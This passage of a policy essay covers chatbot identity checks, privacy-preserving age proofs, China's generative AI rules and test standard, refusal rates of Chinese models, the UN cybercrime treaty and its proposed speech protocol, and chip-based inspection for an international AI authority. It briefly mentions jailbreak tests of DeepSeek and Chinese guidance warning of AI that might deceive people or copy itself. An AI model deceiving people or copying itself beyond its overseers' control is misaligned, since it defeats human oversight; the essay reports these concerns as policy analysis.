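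The Snowden studies measured fear of being watched, not the effect of showing an ID, and other news at the time may explain part of the change. An experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, published in 2014, more closely resembles chatbot use. People answered personal questions from a character on a screen, and those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person was. Telling users that staff may read their conversations and call the police could make them somewhat more afraid to disclose things, including users who want to talk about violent thoughts they don't intend to act on.

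Identity checks can also push people to other services instead of silencing them. David Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that after American states required age checks for pornography, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a rival that didn't comply rose by 48%. AI users could similarly switch to downloadable models, which require no account and have safeguards that are easy to remove.

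In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' real names before letting them post. Malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total, according to the regulator. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from one company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012. China still has a real-name rule.

OpenAI responds to the objection by saying that broad access to general models can coexist with stricter checks on the riskiest uses. The tiers mostly work this way. Both companies let unverified customers review code and fix known flaws, and neither programme requires a passport to ask about abortion or tax. Unverified customers aren't really anonymous, though, because their accounts usually come with an email address, often a payment card, and a log of every conversation.

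The boundary between the tiers also changes. A verified individual with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone outside Red, and individuals can't apply for Red. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic has loosened its restrictions with a narrower filter that lets people ask about their own lab results without being switched to a weaker model. More precise weapons filters reduce the need for identity checks, so people who care about anonymity have a reason to want them.

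### Proving a fact without giving a name

Cryptography can let people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. A government issues a digital credential that contains the holder's date of birth and the government's electronic signature, and the holder's phone stores it. When a chatbot company asks for proof of age, the phone calculates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone holds a validly signed credential with a birth date more than 18 years ago. The company checks the proof against the government's public key and learns nothing else. The phone makes a new proof each time, so two companies can't compare proofs to discover that they have the same customer.

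The European Commission published a design for an age-checking app in July 2025, meant to support such proofs. France requires pornography sites to offer a method under which the site doesn't learn who the visitor is and the checker doesn't learn which site they want to visit. California chose a simpler method, under which a phone's operating system must, from 2027, pass apps an age bracket based on what the owner entered when setting up the device. This requires no ID, but a child can get round it by entering a false birth date, and can get round the cryptographic version by borrowing an adult's phone.

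Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently accepts digital IDs for identity verification. This excludes mobile driving licences, some of which can already confirm that the holder is over 18 without showing a name or address. Both companies require the physical card, which shows everything printed on it. This rule may be meant to prevent forgery, but it means they collect more information than an age limit requires.

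Security and biology programmes have a harder problem, because they need to know a person's job and to keep out anyone they have banned. A university could sign a credential stating that the holder works in a licensed laboratory, and the AI company could accept it without learning the holder's name. To stop banned users from returning, the credential could give each company a different pseudonym for the holder, which would never change. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2024, in which each person could get only one "personhood credential" from an issuer and use it without revealing who they are.

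Such a system would have let OpenAI recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account without knowing whose it was. It would not have given the police a name. The issuer could keep a record linking each pseudonym to a person and disclose it only on a judge's order, but users would then have to trust both the issuer and the courts.

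## China's AI rules and the UN cybercrime treaty

People in China normally sign up for a chatbot with a phone number, and phone companies must link every number to a real person. Officials can therefore find out who asked a question, and the system lacks the pseudonyms and sealed records that Western engineers have proposed. Chinese companies must also test their models for forbidden content before releasing them to the public. Critics of Western safety rules often argue that such rules lead to a system like China's. China and Russia have also sought international rules against harmful information, most recently through a UN treaty on cybercrime. That record affects how far anyone should trust an international AI authority that includes both countries.

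### The registry and the 2023 measures

China opened its algorithm registry in March 2022, under rules for recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which video or news story a user sees next. Companies had to file a description of each algorithm and their own assessment of its safety, but only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise many people. The same rules required companies to promote mainstream values and forbade them to generate fake news, so the registry was part of content control from the start.

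China's rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and machine-written text, took effect in January 2023. They required companies to verify users' identities, for example by phone or identity card number. The Cybersecurity Law had required real names for posting and messaging since 2017, and the new rules extended that policy to deep synthesis.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They require companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability or counts as "fake and harmful information". A company that finds a user breaking the law must restrict or cut off the account, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment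 and file their algorithms.

The measures exempt models that a company or university develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory could build a model that designs pathogens and share it with a closed group without facing this assessment. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to control public opinion, but it would be a serious gap in a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, by contrast, identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

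Officials softened the measures before issuing them. The April 2023 draft would have required a government review of every model and imposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the July version limited the review to services for the public and dropped the fines, but kept the duty to follow socialist values.

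### Thirty-one risks and a pass mark

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that a technical document of early 2024 set the criteria for passing the security assessment. A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. The standard is formally only recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting registration, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

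The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
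| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

None of the 31 items mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A recipe for a nerve agent might fall under the catch-all item for other illegal content or the one for danger to someone's health, but companies do not have to write any test questions about it.

China's AI rules require each company to build a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and update it weekly. Each company must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

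A separate test measures refusals. The company writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so it can make at most 15 mistakes on each sample.

The questions a model must answer have to include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator with a model that refuses all political questions, and the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. The standard also requires companies to bring output closer to "mainstream perception".

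The method resembles the one behind Anthropic's weapons filters, but a 90% pass mark suits censorship much better than weapons safety. One forbidden answer about Tiananmen Square reaches one reader, but nobody would call a model safe if it explained how to make a nerve agent in one test out of ten. The 90% applies to the model's answers before any further filtering, but it would still be a strange target for a rule meant to prevent mass casualties.

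CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### What Chinese models refuse

In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI software, sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo had written the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model refuses ordinary political questions.

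Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, used a less selective set of 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Answers differed more between Chinese and American models than between the Chinese and English languages. This suggests that censored Chinese text in the training data explains only part of the gap between the models, and that the companies' own controls probably explain much of the rest.

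Refusal rates also understate the control of speech, because the standard requires models to answer many political questions in an acceptable way. An answer that gives the official account of Taiwan's status, for example, does not count as a refusal. CAISI's score for agreement with Chinese government narratives measures some of the control that refusal rates miss.

Strict political control has not made Chinese models hard to misuse, as CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek showed. A company can evidently satisfy a demanding political regulator while doing little to stop criminals from using its models.

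The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* argues that censorship damages a whole model, because training it to avoid some subjects makes it less trustworthy on every subject. This is plausible, but the essay offers no measurements, and the success of Chinese companies' downloadable models suggests that any damage has been modest. The essay mainly warns Americans about state laws on algorithmic discrimination, which it says push developers towards officially approved answers, and it does not discuss weapons tests.

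### Which came first

Loesel's claim that China's light technical rules gradually became a political licence is half right, in that the licence is real. On paper a company only files its algorithm, but in July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, were questioning companies' models on political subjects before approving them. These checks turned the filing duty into something close to a prior restraint.

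But the forbidden content stayed largely the same. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the forbidden content in a draft of the standard largely matches China's Content Provisions, 2020 rules that cover all online content. China's rules for internet services from 2000, issued two decades before it had chatbots to regulate, already banned many of the same items, including subversion, harm to the nation's honour and rumours that disturb social order.

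China's AI rules addressed catastrophic risk later and with much less force. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024, advised companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to make malicious software or biological or chemical weapons. The advice was general and came with no test, and the 2025 standard's list of risks does not include it.

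China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives these dangers more weight. Its first version, from September 2024, mentioned weapons and loss of control, and version 2.0 expanded on both a year later. It warns that models learn from text that includes the basic theory of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so extremists might use the models to obtain such weapons. It also makes preventing loss of control one of its main principles. But the framework is guidance and sets no standard that models must pass. Like Biden's order, it covers speech as well as weapons, including false information and influence over public opinion.

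China's changes in 2026 have strengthened the general system more than the rules on catastrophes. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, mentions AI for the first time and calls for ethical rules and better risk monitoring. China has also issued final measures on AI services that simulate human personalities and emotions, according to a list compiled by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and trial rules for the ethical review of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that earlier regulations had already tied ethics compliance to algorithm filing and security assessment.

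China's government extended its long-established censorship system to AI and later began to consider weapons risks, so its case is poor evidence that weapons safeguards cause censorship. It does show how easily the same tools can serve both purposes. If China added 50 questions on pathogens to the mandatory test bank, companies could use the same testers, classifiers and deadlines as before. A country that started with the pathogen questions would have to add the political ones deliberately, but it would already have most of the tools and procedures in place.

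### "Cybersecurity" and "information security"

Western governments generally use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers and data from intruders. Russia and China often prefer "information security", which can also mean protecting a society from information. Under this broader meaning, a true news report about a corrupt minister is a threat, as is a virus that erases hospital records. In 2011 Russia, China and two allies proposed a UN code of conduct that would have committed states to curbing information that undermines other countries' stability.

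Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The 2025 AI standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET's translation uses "safety" for most of the text. Two governments could sign a promise to cooperate on AI safety and mean quite different things by it.

This disagreement recurs throughout the history of the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The Council of Europe already had a cybercrime treaty, the 2001 Budapest Convention, which 82 countries have joined. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts that Russia helped prepare that treaty but never signed it, and presented its own draft in 2016 at a forum for security chiefs in St Petersburg. By 2017 the draft's title referred to "information crime". In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted to begin work on a treaty, over objections from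 the United States and European governments. They feared the proposal would legitimise crackdowns on expression, the Taipei Times (2019) reported.

During the negotiations in Vienna, China proposed a new crime of "dissemination of false information", according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. Russia wanted extremism included. Neither proposal made it into the final text, which is reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). The treaty requires states to outlaw hacking, illegal interception, damage to data and systems, computer fraud and forgery, and laundering the proceeds. Its offences concerning what people share or say cover sexual images of children, attempts to groom a child and intimate images published without consent.

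Russia, which started the process, therefore got a far narrower list of crimes than it had wanted. It refused to endorse even the title, and Cuba complained that the treaty left out terrorism and hate speech, according to *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, an account by the civil society project CADE.

### Evidence of any "serious crime"

The treaty's rules on sharing evidence are much broader than its list of crimes. Walker and Oliveira (2024) observe in *The final call* that many countries mainly wanted wide access to electronic evidence, and that they got it. States must help each other collect such evidence for any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. The crime need not involve a computer, and each country decides which offences carry such sentences.

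Suppose a blogger in Vietnam uses a foreign chatbot to draft an essay calling for free elections. Vietnam punishes propaganda against the state with up to twenty years in prison, so the essay could count as evidence of a serious crime, even though the treaty's list of offences includes nothing like it. Once the treaty is in force, Vietnam could ask the country where the company keeps its data to obtain the conversation and the blogger's identity. The treaty requires every member to give its authorities the power to order anyone on its territory to hand over stored data. An AI company that had checked its customers' passports and kept its logs would hold both the blogger's identity and the conversation.

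The other country may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its essential interests. It also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request's purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. Costa Rica proposed a further exception for political offences, based on the type of crime rather than the requesting government's motives. Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan opposed it, and it is not in the final text.

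Refusing takes some effort, because a government must give its reasons and usually consult the requesting government first. These grounds all permit refusal without requiring it, so a government that also jails critics may be willing to help. Such governments can already help each other without a treaty, so the treaty would mainly make their cooperation more routine and more respectable.

The UN cybercrime treaty limits the reuse of evidence more strictly than critics sometimes acknowledge. A state that receives evidence may use it only for the investigation named in the request, unless the sending state agrees to another use or the evidence helps the accused. This rule prohibits function creep, but the sending state will find it hard to tell whether the receiving police obey it.

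### Article 6 and the vote to delete it

Article 6 requires states to apply the treaty consistently with their obligations under human rights law. Under its second paragraph, nothing in the treaty permits suppressing rights such as freedom of expression, conscience and peaceful assembly. Before negotiators adopted the text in August 2024, Iran demanded a vote on deleting that paragraph and lost 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* lists Russia, India, Venezuela and North Korea among those who voted with Iran. A few days earlier, according to Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime*, Russia had called the treaty "oversaturated with human rights safeguards".

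The vote shows that a large majority of states wanted the treaty to mention free expression. It is less certain how much the paragraph will protect anyone. It limits only the treaty itself, just as the clause disclaiming any licensing power in Trump's June 2026 order limits only that order. A government that arrests a blogger will cite its own criminal code, not the treaty. The first paragraph depends on what each state has already accepted, and China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.

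The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that states must adopt most of the investigative powers but can largely decide how to apply the safeguards. The treaty's text partly supports this objection. It requires every state to respect proportionality and its human rights obligations, but it requires review by a judge or another independent body only "as appropriate".

The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The register in the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* lists three, all from 2026, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, none of which is a liberal democracy. Qatar exempted itself from the articles on child abuse images, grooming and intimate images, which it considers incompatible with Islamic law and its values. By early December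 2026, 96 countries had signed but no others had ratified, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed.

### The attempt to add speech crimes

Some governments are already trying to widen the UN cybercrime treaty, which is not yet in force. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, it also asked the negotiating committee to draft a protocol, an additional agreement that could cover more crimes. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes governments' proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. Its proposal could also make companies that supply advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they should have known that a customer was committing a crime. Russia's draft covers extremism,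 public disorder, offences involving "historical content" and criminal uses of AI.

China had proposed much the same offense for the main treaty, and the new version adds AI. This is the clearest attempt in the treaty's history to turn concern about AI crime into control of speech. China had the idea before the narrow treaty was agreed, but the treaty gave it a second chance, because a committee was already at work and the text allowed for additions.

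Other governments are resisting. Norway argues against new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. Britain wants proof of a gap that neither this treaty nor other international agreements cover. The United States doubts that talks should go ahead before the main treaty has been tested, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly support a protocol but want a more limited one. The committee is due to discuss the matter in January 2027.

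For now, the voting rules favour states that oppose extending the treaty to more speech. Member states cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the treaty has 60 members, and if they can't agree, approval takes two thirds of those present and voting. If all 60 voted, 40 votes would be enough. But only members can vote, so democracies that stay out because they distrust the treaty would leave the decision to governments that want it to cover more speech. A protocol binds only the states that join it, which limits the damage but would not protect people living in those states.

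### Who would define the remit of an AI authority?

No international body can inspect a frontier model or stop a company from training one. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments on AI, but neither can give orders. Some researchers want a stronger authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

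Such an authority would achieve little without China, which has many of the world's leading AI developers. China would therefore help to write the authority's remit. In April 2026 a Chinese envoy said that China "firmly supports" the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). If the remit covered "threats to security" from AI, China could argue in good faith that it included false information, because China's own definition of such threats does.

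In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates phone networks and radio frequencies, met in Dubai to revise a treaty on telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states tried to extend it to the internet. The final text widened the treaty by adding an article on unwanted bulk messages, which the United States said could justify inspecting content. Eighty-nine countries signed, and 55, including the United States and Britain, did not.

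The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* predicts a different route, in which the United States sets up a licensing system at home and uses export controls on chips to make other countries copy it. The article criticises a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause the construction of data centres. One condition for ending the pause is federal approval of AI products, to ensure that they do not threaten "working families, privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity". The article is right that a censor could use a standard that loose. Its claim that safety is only a pretext has much weaker support, such as the presence of two Chinese policy experts on a panel about existential risk.

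In September 2025, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with an AI system to verify compliance. The administration was willing to consider international checks on biological weapons while refusing a general authority over AI.

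China's own position also limits what such an authority could do. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promoted "digital sovereignty", the principle that every country may choose its own path in developing AI. A government that holds this view will want freedom to censor at home, but it has a weaker case for telling Americans what their chatbots may say. It will also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which may hinder an AI authority more than any dispute over speech.

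### Inspecting chips instead of answers

People who favour international oversight reply that inspectors could carry out much of it without reading anything a model writes or judging its answers on political subjects such as Taiwan. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. An authority could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later visit data centres to count them.

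Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct the model. The company would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat a small part of it to see whether they got the same fingerprint. A match would be good evidence of how much computing power the company had used, which the inspectors could compare with an agreed limit. Repeating the work requires some of the company's training data, so the inspectors would need a secure computer that processes the data without showing it to them.

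Nuclear inspection suggests that an international agency can stay within a technical remit. Russia and China have belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency for decades, and neither has turned it into a regulator of speech. Its inspectors deal with uranium and plutonium, and their instruments would not help a government suppress a newspaper. Chip inspectors would be nearly as poorly equipped to suppress speech.

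But counting chips measures the size of a training run, not what the finished model can do. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels, which is why Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, so any fixed limit will gradually let through increasingly dangerous models. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, an authority would have to question it, and someone would have to choose the questions. They could ask only about pathogens, nerve agents and computer attacks, but a limit on chips would no longer guarantee that they kept to those subjects.

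Inspecting hardware would not prevent retaliation either. A body that could cut off a company's supply of chips could threaten to do so if the company's chatbot embarrassed a member government, regardless of what the body's inspectors were supposed to measure.

Governments could keep the authority's remit narrow by listing the dangers in its founding treaty, as California's legislature listed them in SB 53, and requiring every member to ratify any addition. Any member could then veto adding "false information" to protect free speech, but it could also veto adding an unforeseen danger to protect its own weapons programme.
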